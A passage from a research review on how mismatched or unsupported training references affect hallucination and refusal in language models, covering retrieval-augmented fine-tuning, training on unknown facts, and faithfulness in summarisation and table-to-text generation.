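| PubMed (medical yes/no questions) | 59.70 | 71.60 | 73.30 |
| HotPotQA | 6.38 | 4.41 | 35.28 |
| HuggingFace | 61.06 | 42.59 | 74.00 |
| Torch Hub | 84.94 | 82.80 | 84.95 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 86.56 | 60.29 | 86.86 |

On the last two tests, the *RAFT* model with documents did no better than the ordinary model without them. Either model could have reached those scores largely from memory. Giving documents to the model trained without them reduced its score on four of the five tests, by as much as 26 points, which suggests that it had not learned to handle them. The *RAFT* model's explanations account for part of its advantage on the other tests. When Zhang, Patil and colleagues trained it to give answers without explanations, its HotPotQA score fell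 from 35.28 to 25.62.

*RAFT* can still suit its purpose, since a company that tests a model on its own manuals may well want the model to remember them. But the memorised facts won't help with a new collection, and the habit of answering without a source could do harm there. The study doesn't test this because, by design, it uses only documents from the training collection.

### Learning to ignore the right documents

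A model should sometimes ignore the document it is given. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Llama 2 13B was asked who plays Jason in the television series *General Hospital*. The model answered correctly from memory, but it answered incorrectly when given a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who plays a different character.

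Yoran and colleagues trained the model by pairing each question, or each step of a multi-step question, with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. The reference answer stayed the same whichever passage was used. Up to two thirds of the passages could therefore lack the answer, although some low-ranked results probably contained it. The training sets were small, with 1,000 examples from Natural Questions and about 1,500 from each of two datasets of multi-step questions.

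They compared this model with one trained without passages and one trained only with top results. The table shows the mixture's average lead over each, in points, across the three datasets.

| Passage supplied at test time | Advantage over training without passages | Advantage over training with top results only |
|---|---|---|
| Top result | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Low-ranked result | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Random passage | 2.4 | 3.2 |

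Training with poor passages barely helped the model when the search worked, but it did help when the passage was irrelevant. With random passages, the model did about as well as one trained and tested without any. It still used relevant passages, answering 45.7% of Natural Questions correctly with the top search result, compared with 34.1% for a trained model without passages.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that unhelpful training passages teach a model to disregard all passages. But Yoran and colleagues trained on few examples, and Goyal and colleagues saw a decline only as training went on. The bad passages that Yoran and colleagues used were also easy to recognise, at least when they came from another question, whereas ELI5's documents are usually on the right topic even when they lack the answer.

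Unlike most dataset builders, Yoran and colleagues also dropped single-step questions that GPT-3, a much larger model, could not answer from memory, "to not train our models to hallucinate". The remaining questions were therefore more likely to be ones that Llama 2 could already answer from memory, though they acknowledge that the smaller model may not be able to answer everything GPT-3 can. They didn't test what happens without the filter, and they scored only whether answers were right, so their results don't show whether the model became less likely to decline to answer.

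*RA-DIT* (2023) describes a training recipe that turns each retrieved passage into a separate example with the same target answer, whether or not the passage is useful. The training data also include SQuAD 2.0, where the target is "I don't know" if the passage can't answer the question. The trained model tended to give that reply when a search returned the wrong passage.

### Training without any documents

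Experiments can also test what documents contribute by leaving them out of training. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (*Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 29,000 instructions and responses. They trained one version of each model with relevant passages placed before the sentences those passages supported, and the other on the same responses without the passages.

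When both versions received documents at test time, the ones trained with passages scored an average of 5.5 points higher across 11 datasets. The difference was larger on a test whose documents contradict common knowledge, where scores rose from 54 to 75 for Llama 2, from 61 to 72 for Llama 3.1 and from 58 to 71 for Qwen. Without documents at test time, the versions trained with passages did worse.

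Lee and colleagues also measured the models' attention as they answered. Models trained with passages attended most to the supplied document for 61% of the words they wrote, compared with 24% for models trained without passages, which attended mostly to what they had already written. For Llama 3.1, the researchers also compared the model's internal activations with and without a document in the input. The average similarity was 0.55 after training with passages and 0.83 after training without them, so the document changed the activations more in the model trained with passages.

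Lee and colleagues then trained models on false facts to see where the knowledge was stored. The model trained without passages memorised more of the false facts and lost more of its earlier knowledge than the model trained with them. When a passage states the target, the model seems to learn to copy the fact instead of storing it. If so, when a supporting document lacks part of the reference answer, the model has to memorise or guess that part, much as if it had no document. They did not test this case, and they assume throughout that the documents are relevant and reliable.

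Leaving out a document differs from supplying an unhelpful one because a missing document is easy to notice. Lee and colleagues varied the share of training examples with passages from 0 to 100%. A larger share generally improved answers from documents and slightly weakened answers from memory, and an even split gave the best balance. Using two separate models, chosen by whether the question came with a document, gave an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for a single model trained on a mixture. That rule would fail on mismatched data, where every question comes with a document but the document may not help.

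The advantage of training only on relevant passages shrank as Lee and colleagues supplied more search results, up to 20 per question. They suspect that models trained this way rely too heavily on their documents, including distracting ones. This fits with Yoran and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on top results did worse with random passages than one whose training included them.

### A reading ability that fine-tuning hides

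*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* tests how well models read supplied text by planting a sentence, such as a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, in a long, unrelated text and asking the model to find it. The researchers compared eight open models before and after their developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions, and most made more errors afterwards.

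The errors depended on the format of the prompt. Chat models receive special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. When Wang and colleagues removed these markers, the fine-tuned models made fewer errors, in some cases fewer than before fine-tuning. The models could therefore still find the sentence, but had learned to give the user's text less weight when the markers identified it as the user's. A model that ignores its documents after fine-tuning may likewise still be able to read them.

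To find the likely cause, Wang and colleagues estimated how many training responses depend on the user's text, using a small model's attention to that text while processing the response. By their chosen threshold, only 10% to 23% of responses did in the three datasets they examined. They added a special token to these examples and fine-tuned three models on each dataset. With the token in the prompt, scores on SQuAD rose in all nine cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The largest improvement was on the planted-sentence test, where a Llama 2 model's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.70.

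The token helps a model distinguish examples that require reading from those that do not, a distinction that mismatched data blur. But the experiment did not change which documents the examples contained. It also can't show anything about declining to answer, because the researchers had removed refusals from two of the three datasets.

### What has been tried with long answers

These experiments test question answering almost entirely on short answers. Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on longer text. They built image-description models from their language models, and those built from models trained with passages made fewer false statements late in long descriptions. Images are a different kind of evidence from web pages, but the result suggests that training with reliable sources can help a model stay accurate over a whole paragraph.

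*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies long answers directly. A model writes several answers from retrieved passages and earns a higher reward when a checker finds more of the sentences supported. An answer with two unsupported sentences out of eight earns 0.75. Rewarding support alone led models to take shortcuts, such as copying from the passages. The study also tracks empty sentences, refusals and answer length, since a model can improve its score by writing less of substance. It varies the reward, not the training documents, so it doesn't show what effect imitating unsupported answers would have had.

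A direct test of the claim would keep the questions and long reference answers the same and change only the documents. Researchers could train one model with documents that support every sentence of the answers, another with documents that support half of the sentences and a third with documents that support none. They would then swap the documents at test time, include questions that the documents can't answer and count unsupported sentences. They would need to repeat each run several times because Joren and colleagues' training was so unstable. None of the experiments in the table does this.

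| Study | What varied in training | What the researchers measured | Answers tested | Refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | Share of targets changed to "I don't know", 0 or 20% | Correct, declined and wrong replies | Short | Yes |
| Zhang, Peng and colleagues | Share of sufficient texts, 0 to 100%, and whether both kinds of text came with the same questions | Answering and declining on paired texts | Short | Yes |
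| Zhang, Patil and colleagues | Share of examples that include the document with the answer | Accuracy when that document is present | Short | No |
| Yoran and colleagues | No passages, top results only, or a mixture with poor passages | Accuracy with good, poor and random passages | Short | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Share of examples with a relevant passage, 0 to 100% | Accuracy with and without documents, attention | Short, plus image descriptions | No |
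| Wang and colleagues | A token on examples that depend on the user's text | Finding a planted sentence, reading comprehension | Mostly short | No |
| *Copying Is Not Grounding* | Reward for supported sentences | Support, copying, empty sentences, length | Long | Yes |

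## Experiments that vary whether the model already knows the answer

Most experiments with training documents do not control for what the model already knows. A rival view is that this knowledge matters more than the documents. On this view, training does harm when the model must learn to state facts it does not know, as in the imitation argument, and a poor document matters only because it leaves the model with no other source for those facts. Researchers have tested this view mainly with closed-book questions, which a model answers without any document.

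### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short factual questions such as where a person was born. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

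| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with all ten sets | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some sets | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but a random draw sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No right answer in 170 | 36% |

They then built training sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share of unknown facts from 0 to 100%. The test questions were about other people, places and works, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training. A drop in accuracy therefore means the model now gets wrong some facts it could state before. In this study, hallucination means a false answer of that kind.

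Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and the drop was larger with longer training. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best score on a separate development set, after five to ten passes through the data, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the unknown examples clearly lowered it. The model learns unknown answers much more slowly than known ones, and it had learned only a small fraction of them by the early stopping point.

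A simple formula fits the results well. If K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the training set, then

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

Learning the unknown facts in a training set that is half known and half unknown should thus lower accuracy by about four points. Accuracy actually fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. The damage was worst when every training fact was unknown, with accuracy on highly known test questions falling from 95.6% at early stopping to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question absent from the training data.

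Krishna and colleagues' model went through ELI5 about 47 times, which is close to the harmful setting in these results. Joren and colleagues' models made only two passes, too few to learn many unknown facts if the same pattern holds, yet they stopped declining to answer. Losing refusals and losing known facts are probably separate effects, and losing refusals seems to take much less training.

Gekhman and colleagues also changed the answers to the unknown examples to "I don't know". With the evenly mixed set and early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%. Longer training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

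### Guesses that copy the training targets

A drop in accuracy on known facts does not show what a model does with questions it can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied those questions directly, using Llama 2 7B. They suggest that the model learns a single "blind guess" for all the training examples it can't answer from memory:

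P_unf = the P that minimises Σᵢ loss(P, sᵢ)

The sum is over the unfamiliar examples, and sᵢ is the target for example i. In training by imitation, the loss is lowest when P matches the mix of those targets. This is the earlier argument applied to all unfamiliar questions pooled together.

One experiment trained two models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the target answers for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

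One experiment tested refusals on TriviaQA, a dataset of questions with short written answers. As the questions became less familiar, a model trained to answer everything gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions declined more often. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and its rate of declining did not depend on familiarity. The number of refusals in the training data therefore matters less than which questions they are given for.

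This may help explain why Joren and colleagues had so little success with refusals. They assigned refusals at random or based on the document, never based on what the model knew. But their training was also short and unstable, so the comparison is rough.

Kang and colleagues then tested the model on biographies and plot summaries, where a single answer mixes familiar and unfamiliar facts. After training to imitate reference texts, the model wrote biographies in which 47% of the facts were true and plot summaries in which 45% were. Further training by reinforcement learning, with a reward model (a second model that scores answers) built to give low scores to unfamiliar claims, raised these figures to 64% and 80%. When asked about the television series *Sam and Friends*, the model trained only by imitation described a small yellow dog, while the model trained further said only that the series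 consisted of short films with puppets. These long-answer experiments changed the reward but not the reference texts, so they don't measure how much harm the unfamiliar facts in those texts did.

### A small model trained on a larger model's answers

If training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to guess, a small model should guess more after training on a more knowledgeable model's answers than after training on its own. Wee and Baghdadi tested this in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) with LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They had each model answer the TriviaQA training questions, kept the correct answers, and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on each of the two resulting sets.

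On 17,524 new questions, the small model gave more wrong answers after training on the larger model's set than after training on its own. This was true at every training length from one to five passes, and the increase averaged 125%. After five passes, the small model gave 1,134 wrong answers when trained on the larger model's set and 426 when trained on its own.

Wee and Baghdadi conclude that this confirms the hypothesis, but the two sets also differ in how many "I don't know" targets they contain. The larger model got more questions right, so its set had fewer. After training on that set, the small model declined 7,872 fewer times over the five training lengths combined, giving 3,935 more right answers and 3,937 more wrong ones. A model that had merely become more willing to answer could produce the same result. The experiment lacks a control like Kang and colleagues' third condition,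 a set with equally many refusals placed without regard to what the model knows.

### Lost facts or a habit of guessing

Later studies have reproduced the harm from training on unknown facts in other models but differ on its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

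One experiment tested whether the model was picking up a general habit of answering without knowledge. If so, the names in the new facts should make little difference. The model learned which countries various invented places belong to. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million new facts, accuracy on known facts had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than four with the codes.

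Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference by interference between similar entries in the model's memory. They treat each stored fact as a link from a vector k for the subject to a vector u for the answer. One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the score of a possible answer y for an old subject h by

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how much two vectors point the same way. The last factor is large when the two subjects have similar vectors. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, while learning the same about a code hardly changes that answer. A test with 10,000 facts and four kinds of name supports this. The loss in accuracy grew from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for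 the most realistic names, as the model's vectors for the names became more similar to those for real cities.

This is good evidence about lost facts, but it doesn't refute the imitation argument. The model could answer every test question before training, whereas the imitation argument is mainly about questions that it can't answer. A model could also learn to guess about codes without starting to guess about real cities. Kang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar questions are therefore compatible with interference, and both effects may occur in the same model.

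Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled the model's knowledge more tightly by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B some of these facts in further pre-training and withheld others. They then fine-tuned the model on questions in which all the facts of one kind, such as universities, were new. After three passes, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, and accuracy on other kinds and on real-world questions fell by less.

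For the same number of new facts, the damage was worse when the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. Adding a small amount of known facts late in training undid much of the damage. Early stopping may therefore protect a model less when unfamiliar facts are concentrated in one kind of question than when they are mixed with familiar ones, as in Gekhman and colleagues' data.

### The same test with long answers

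A long answer usually contains both facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, so researchers have to classify each claim separately. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stick to What You Know* for about 3,500 answers that volunteers had written to open-ended prompts. For each factual claim, one model wrote five questions and another, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if Qwen gave a supporting answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. About 79% of the claims met this standard.

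They then trained the model on three versions of the data. All three used the same prompts and had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but they differed in the share of facts required by the answers that were known. The table shows the results when the models wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Share of claims supported |
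|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The model trained only on known claims made about 2,500 unsupported claims, compared with 5,700 for the model trained only on unknown claims. But much of the improvement came from refusing to write 214 biographies. If those were mostly of obscure people, the rest would be easier to get right. The known-only model also made fewer supported claims than either of the others. The harm did not grow steadily with the share of unknown claims, since the 50% and 0% versions were about equally accurate.

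The refusals are the most striking result, because all three models had trained on the same number of them. A likely reason is that the refusals were given where too little known material remained for an answer. A model can learn from this to refuse when it lacks knowledge, but only if its other training answers don't also teach it to state facts it doesn't know. This would be Kang and colleagues' effect in long answers. Becker and colleagues ran the comparison with only one model and one dataset, and the known-only answers were also somewhat longer, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 12.6 in the unknown-only version.

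*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar effect in three chat models of about seven billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text to write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. Training on true text did not always improve accuracy. The share of correct claims in Llama 2's plot summaries fell from 47% before training to 26% afterwards.

The researchers then used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which Wikipedia claims the model would treat as true. Training only on those claims raised accuracy by 6 to 30 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and subject. In the ninth, the probe rejected every claim. Training examples contained the same number of claims with and without the probe, so shorter training texts can't explain the gain. But the probe tended to favour less detailed claims when applied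 to text the models had written, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write vaguer statements, which are easier to get right.

### Both variables at once

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, sorted about 17,000 short-answer test questions by whether three retrieved Wikipedia passages contained the answer and whether the model could give it without them. For Llama 2 7B, the answer was in both the passages and the model's memory for 16% of the questions, only in the passages for 44%, only in the model's memory for 7%, and in neither for 34%.

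Whether the passages contain the answer is only weakly related to whether the model already knows it. The 7-billion-parameter model did not know the answer to 82% of the questions whose passages lacked it, and to 74% of those whose passages contained it. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 68% and 56%. An experiment that replaces good documents with poor ones therefore also creates many examples in which neither the documents nor the model's own knowledge supplies the answer, and the share of such examples depends on the model.

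The next table shows which combinations of training document and prior knowledge the studies cover. Closed-book experiments need a separate row because a model can detect a missing document more easily than an unhelpful one.

| Training input | Model knows the answer | Model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Document holds the answer | Goyal and colleagues: less reliance on documents late in training | Goyal and colleagues: more reliance on documents, in their theory |
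| Document lacks the answer | Yoran and colleagues, approximately: better handling of irrelevant passages | Joren and colleagues, and *RAFT*, mixed with other cases |
| No document | Gekhman and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues, Dang and colleagues: little or no loss of known facts | The same three studies: loss of known facts. Kang and colleagues: guesses that copy the targets. Becker and colleagues: more unsupported claims, fewer refusals |

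Training should do the most harm when the document lacks the answer and the model doesn't know it. On both the lowest-loss and imitation arguments, the model would learn to guess in this case, while Goyal and colleagues' gradient argument has no clear implication. If training lasts long enough for the model to memorise the answer, interference also damages its knowledge of similar facts. If the document or the model's memory contains the answer, the model has a sound basis for it, and the main risk is that it learns to rely on one source when it should use the other.

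None of these studies isolates that case. Joren and colleagues probably came closest. Mistral could answer few of the MuSiQue test questions without text, so most of their training examples with insufficient text must also have been ones it couldn't answer from memory. But they didn't train a comparison model on examples with insufficient text whose answers the model already knew. Sun and colleagues tested three existing models trained to cope with poor passages. Two of them, including Yoran and colleagues' model, never declined a question, but the third could decline. Those models had also been trained on a mixture of cases. Sun and colleagues then built new training data in which the preferred reply is "I don't know" whenever neither the model's memory nor the passages provide the answer.

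Becker and colleagues' three training sets have the same prompts and the same number of refusals, but differ in the share of claims the model already knows. Researchers could adapt them to isolate the effect of that knowledge when source documents do not support the long answers. They would only need to add the same unhelpful documents to all three sets.

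## Evidence from summaries, table descriptions and dialogue

None of the question-answering experiments kept long reference answers the same while training on better documents. Researchers have made similar comparisons with models that write news summaries, table descriptions or conversational replies from a source the text should follow. The reference texts often included information that was not in the source, and several groups corrected the data and trained again. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2022 and used models far smaller than today's, so it is better evidence about how mismatched data affects training than about how often current models hallucinate.

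### Game reports that say more than their tables

Wiseman and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, built RotoWire, a dataset that pairs professionally written reports on basketball games with the games' statistics. The reporters also drew on knowledge beyond those statistics. One report mentions that a player had just missed 11 games with a knee injury, which a table of points and rebounds cannot show. *Map&Make* (2025) uses the same dataset to build tables from reports, and notes that the reports often cover recent form, winning streaks and upcoming fixtures.

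Shorter descriptions can also include claims that their sources do not support. WikiBio pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, found that 62% of WikiBio's reference texts mention something missing from the table. They also point out that word-overlap scores penalize a model for leaving this information out, so a more faithful model can score lower.

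In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2020) estimated that about 40% of the content of RotoWire's reports has no match in the tables. In 30 reports sorted by hand, 44% of the unsupported sentences were about earlier games or a player's career, and 21% were about the schedule. Wang then removed passages in which the table confirmed none of the numbers and trained three existing models on the shortened reports.

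The test measured the share of statistics in a model's report that agreed with the table. This share rose from 74.8% to 79.9% for one model and from 87.5% to 91.5% for another. The average gain across all three models was 2.7 points, which implies that the third model's share fell by about one point. The two improved models' reports contained almost as many statistics as before, so the gains did not come from leaving statistics out.

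The measure mostly excludes claims that can't be checked against a table, such as an injury, so the gain came mainly from copying numbers that were already in the table. Wang argues that the unsupported sentences had interfered with learning when and what to copy. The result is direct evidence, though from small models, that mismatched references can make a model worse at using its source.

### Correcting the source and keeping the text

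In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) corrected the sources instead of the reference texts. They used a dataset of restaurant descriptions that crowd workers had written from short lists of facts. For example, one list included a riverside location and a price range for a coffee shop called Cotto, but the worker's description put the shop in the city centre and left out the price. Dušek and colleagues wrote a program that read each description and changed the list to match it. In 200 examples checked by hand, the program's error rate was 4.2%.

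They trained a model, TGen, on several versions of the data. The table shows TGen's errors on the original test set as a percentage of the facts in the lists, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the results with a reranker, which picks the candidate text with the fewest apparent errors.

| Training data | Facts added | Facts left out | Wrong values | All errors | All errors, with reranker |
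|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 | 4.27 |
| Only additions corrected | 0.01 | 13.08 | 0.00 | 13.09 | 3.09 |
| Only omissions corrected | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 2.61 | 0.53 |
| Fully corrected | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Correcting the data removed 94% of the errors without the reranker and 97% with it. Nearly all of these errors were omissions. Added facts, which count most clearly as hallucination, were rare from the start and became slightly more common after the correction in the version without the reranker. The experiment shows that training on mismatched data can teach a model to leave facts out.

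Additions were probably rare partly because each list came with about eight descriptions by different people. A detail that one worker invented would seldom appear in the most probable text. ELI5 has only one reference answer per question, so a model has less chance to learn which details are unusual.

Better matching may not account for the whole improvement. Correction also raised the number of different lists from 4,862 to 8,362, and Dušek and colleagues acknowledge that more varied examples could have helped. A second model, SC-LSTM, improved only from 31.5% to 29.4%, so the benefit also depends on the model.

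### News summaries with facts missing from the article

XSum contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the journalist's introduction to the article, and the rest of the article serves as the source. One reference summary mentions the 2016 London mayoral election, but the year does not appear in its article.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three trained annotators examine summaries of 500 articles. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three marked at least one word as misstating the article or adding to it.

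| Writer | Misstated the article | Added to the article | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| PtGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S, a transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S, a transformer with pre-training | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |

The models added unsupported content almost as often as the journalists did, which would make sense if they had learned to do so from the references. But they misstated the article more than twice as often as the journalists, which is hard to explain by copying from the references. Maynez and colleagues attribute these misstatements to a poor understanding of the article as a whole.

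Most of the models' unsupported content was false. Annotators could consult Wikipedia or search the web, and all three annotators judged only 3% to 11% of the hallucinated summaries to be true, depending on the model. A pre-trained model had the highest share. Another pre-trained model correctly supplied the missing year, 2016, but in the same sentence invented an MP called "Zac Goldwin". The imitation argument predicts this pattern, because the models learned to add background as the journalists did but lacked the journalists' knowledge.

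The audit did not include a model trained on faithful summaries, so it can't show how much of the problem came from the references. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found that models trained on XSum were less faithful than models trained on CNN/DailyMail, another news dataset. But XSum requires more rewording, which could also cause errors, whereas models trained on CNN/DailyMail mostly copy from the article. XSum may also be an extreme case. Ji and colleagues cite an analysis of three other summarization systems in which 25% of the summaries contained hallucinated content.

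### Removing bad references

Builders of headline datasets often shorten the source article, which removes information that supports the headline. In the usual version of Gigaword, a large news collection, the model receives only an article's first sentence and has to write the headline. Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, asked three people to judge 1,000 examples. The first sentence supported 70.3% of the headlines, and the full article supported 92.8%. For a Japanese dataset, the first three sentences supported 61.4% and the full article 94.2%. ELI5's supporting documents lose information in a similar way.

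Matsumaru and colleagues then trained an English entailment model on these judgments and a Japanese one on crowd workers' labels for other examples. They used the models to remove examples with unsupported headlines from the training data, which cut 29% of the English examples and 51% of the Japanese ones. They then trained a headline model on the remaining examples and used it to write new headlines for the removed articles, which restored the dataset to its full size.

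One person judged 109 headlines from each model. The number of truthful headlines rose from 84 to 93 in English and from 98 to 101 in Japanese, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The English entailment model gave a clearer result on 10,000 headlines. It classified 85.8% as supported when the headline model was trained on all the data, 91.5% after filtering, and 93.6% after filtering and replacement. But the same entailment model had selected the training data, so its scores may be too high for headlines with the kinds of errors it fails to detect.

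The headlines show how filtering can help. One source sentence says suspected militants killed five men in a village patrol, without naming a place. The model trained on all the data added "in Kashmir" to its headline, although the killings took place in southern Egypt. The model trained on the filtered data gave no location.

### Skipping the examples with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, proposed loss truncation, which needs no separate detector. They read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% required facts missing from the source. The average loss on these was 34.3, compared with 20.5 on the others. Loss truncation trains a model normally at first, then tracks recent losses and skips every example whose loss is among the highest, such as the top 20%.

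The ordinary loss has no upper limit, so a few references that the model finds nearly impossible can have a large effect on training. Kang and Hashimoto instead want to reduce the total variation distance between the model's texts and the references. This distance is 0 if nobody could tell the two apart and 1 if anyone always could. They prove that after removing any fraction c of the data,

TV² ≤ ½ KL(p_t ‖ p) + 2c + c²

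Here TV is the distance between the model and the full data, p_t is the distribution of the remaining references, and p is the model's distribution. Training on the remaining examples reduces the KL term. In the main experiment, c was 0.6, so the last two terms add up to 1.56. TV can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative at that setting. Only 35% of the examples needed new facts, so dropping 60% must also have removed many good ones.

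Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article. Headlines from the new method scored 3.79, compared with 3.63 for those written by people and 3.51 for those from ordinary training with beam search. The new method changed the training by using loss truncation, but it also generated several candidate headlines and chose from the most probable tenth, so these ratings don't show how much of the gain came from the training. In a separate comparison without this selection, loss truncation raised a score of human-judged quality from 0.58 to 0.70.

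In principle, loss truncation should remove the examples that are most harmful according to the imitation argument, those with facts that neither the source nor what the model has already learned makes likely. But like the likelihood-based detectors, it would miss unsupported facts that the model has already learned.

In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) tested the method on five datasets of summaries and simplified texts. They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, date, number or, in medical texts, a condition that was missing from the source. They also tried removing just the reference sentences that contained such details, or removing the whole example. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated outputs from one run of each.

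| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Unsupported sentences removed | Whole examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1 | 58.8 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

Loss truncation helped on every dataset, but often only a little. Flores and Cohan explain that most words in a faulty reference are ordinary, so one invented name hardly changes the total loss. After one pass through XSum, the average loss was 0.049 on faulty references and 0.043 on good ones, which is too close to tell them apart.

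The problem would probably be worse in a long answer, where an unsupported figure is one token among well over a hundred. Flores and Cohan tried choosing which examples to skip based only on the loss on names, dates and similar words. This cut the rate on Cochrane to 20.6% but did worse than ordinary loss truncation on MedEasi, CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

Even removing 46% of XSum's examples lowered the rate by less than eight points. But Flores and Cohan started from a model that had already been trained on XSum, including the faulty references they later removed, so the small drop does not rule out those references as the main cause. It shows that their effect was hard to undo, but not what the rate would have been if the model had never been trained on them.

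Some of Cochrane's reference summaries end with a sentence on how current the evidence is, including a date that is not in the source. The fine-tuned models learned to add this sentence, with incorrect dates.

### Labelling bad references instead of removing them

*Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) keeps every WikiBio example in the training data. It scores each one for unsupported content, sorts the examples into five levels by score, and puts a token for the level at the start of the input. After training, the user always supplies the token for the lowest level.

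One version of the score is the share of words in the reference that do not appear in the table. Another compares the probabilities that two language models give each word, when only one model has the table as input. Suppose the reference calls someone "a French writer" and the table gives the profession but not the nationality. After "a", the model with the table gives "writer" a high probability, so it gives "French" a lower probability than the other model does. The score is the share of words that the model with the table both predicts incorrectly and gives a lower probability than the other model does. Bouke's 2026 detector uses a similar comparison.

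People rated sentences generated for 200 test examples. Ordinary training produced fully faithful sentences 51% of the time. With control tokens, this rose to 76% using the word-overlap score and 66% using the two language models. The sentences mentioned an average of 4.5 table entries with ordinary training, 4.3 with word overlap and 4.5 with the language models. So at least with the language models, the gain in faithfulness did not come from covering less of the table.

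Filippova also trained a model on only the 20% of examples with the least unsupported content, as measured by word overlap. On an automatic measure, precision barely rose, from 75.9 with ordinary training to 76.3, while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. Discarding four fifths of the data seems to have hurt recall more than it helped precision. The control tokens let the model learn from mismatched examples without always imitating their unsupported content. However, they require a usable score for every example, and word overlap would be a poor score for Reddit answers that paraphrase a web page.

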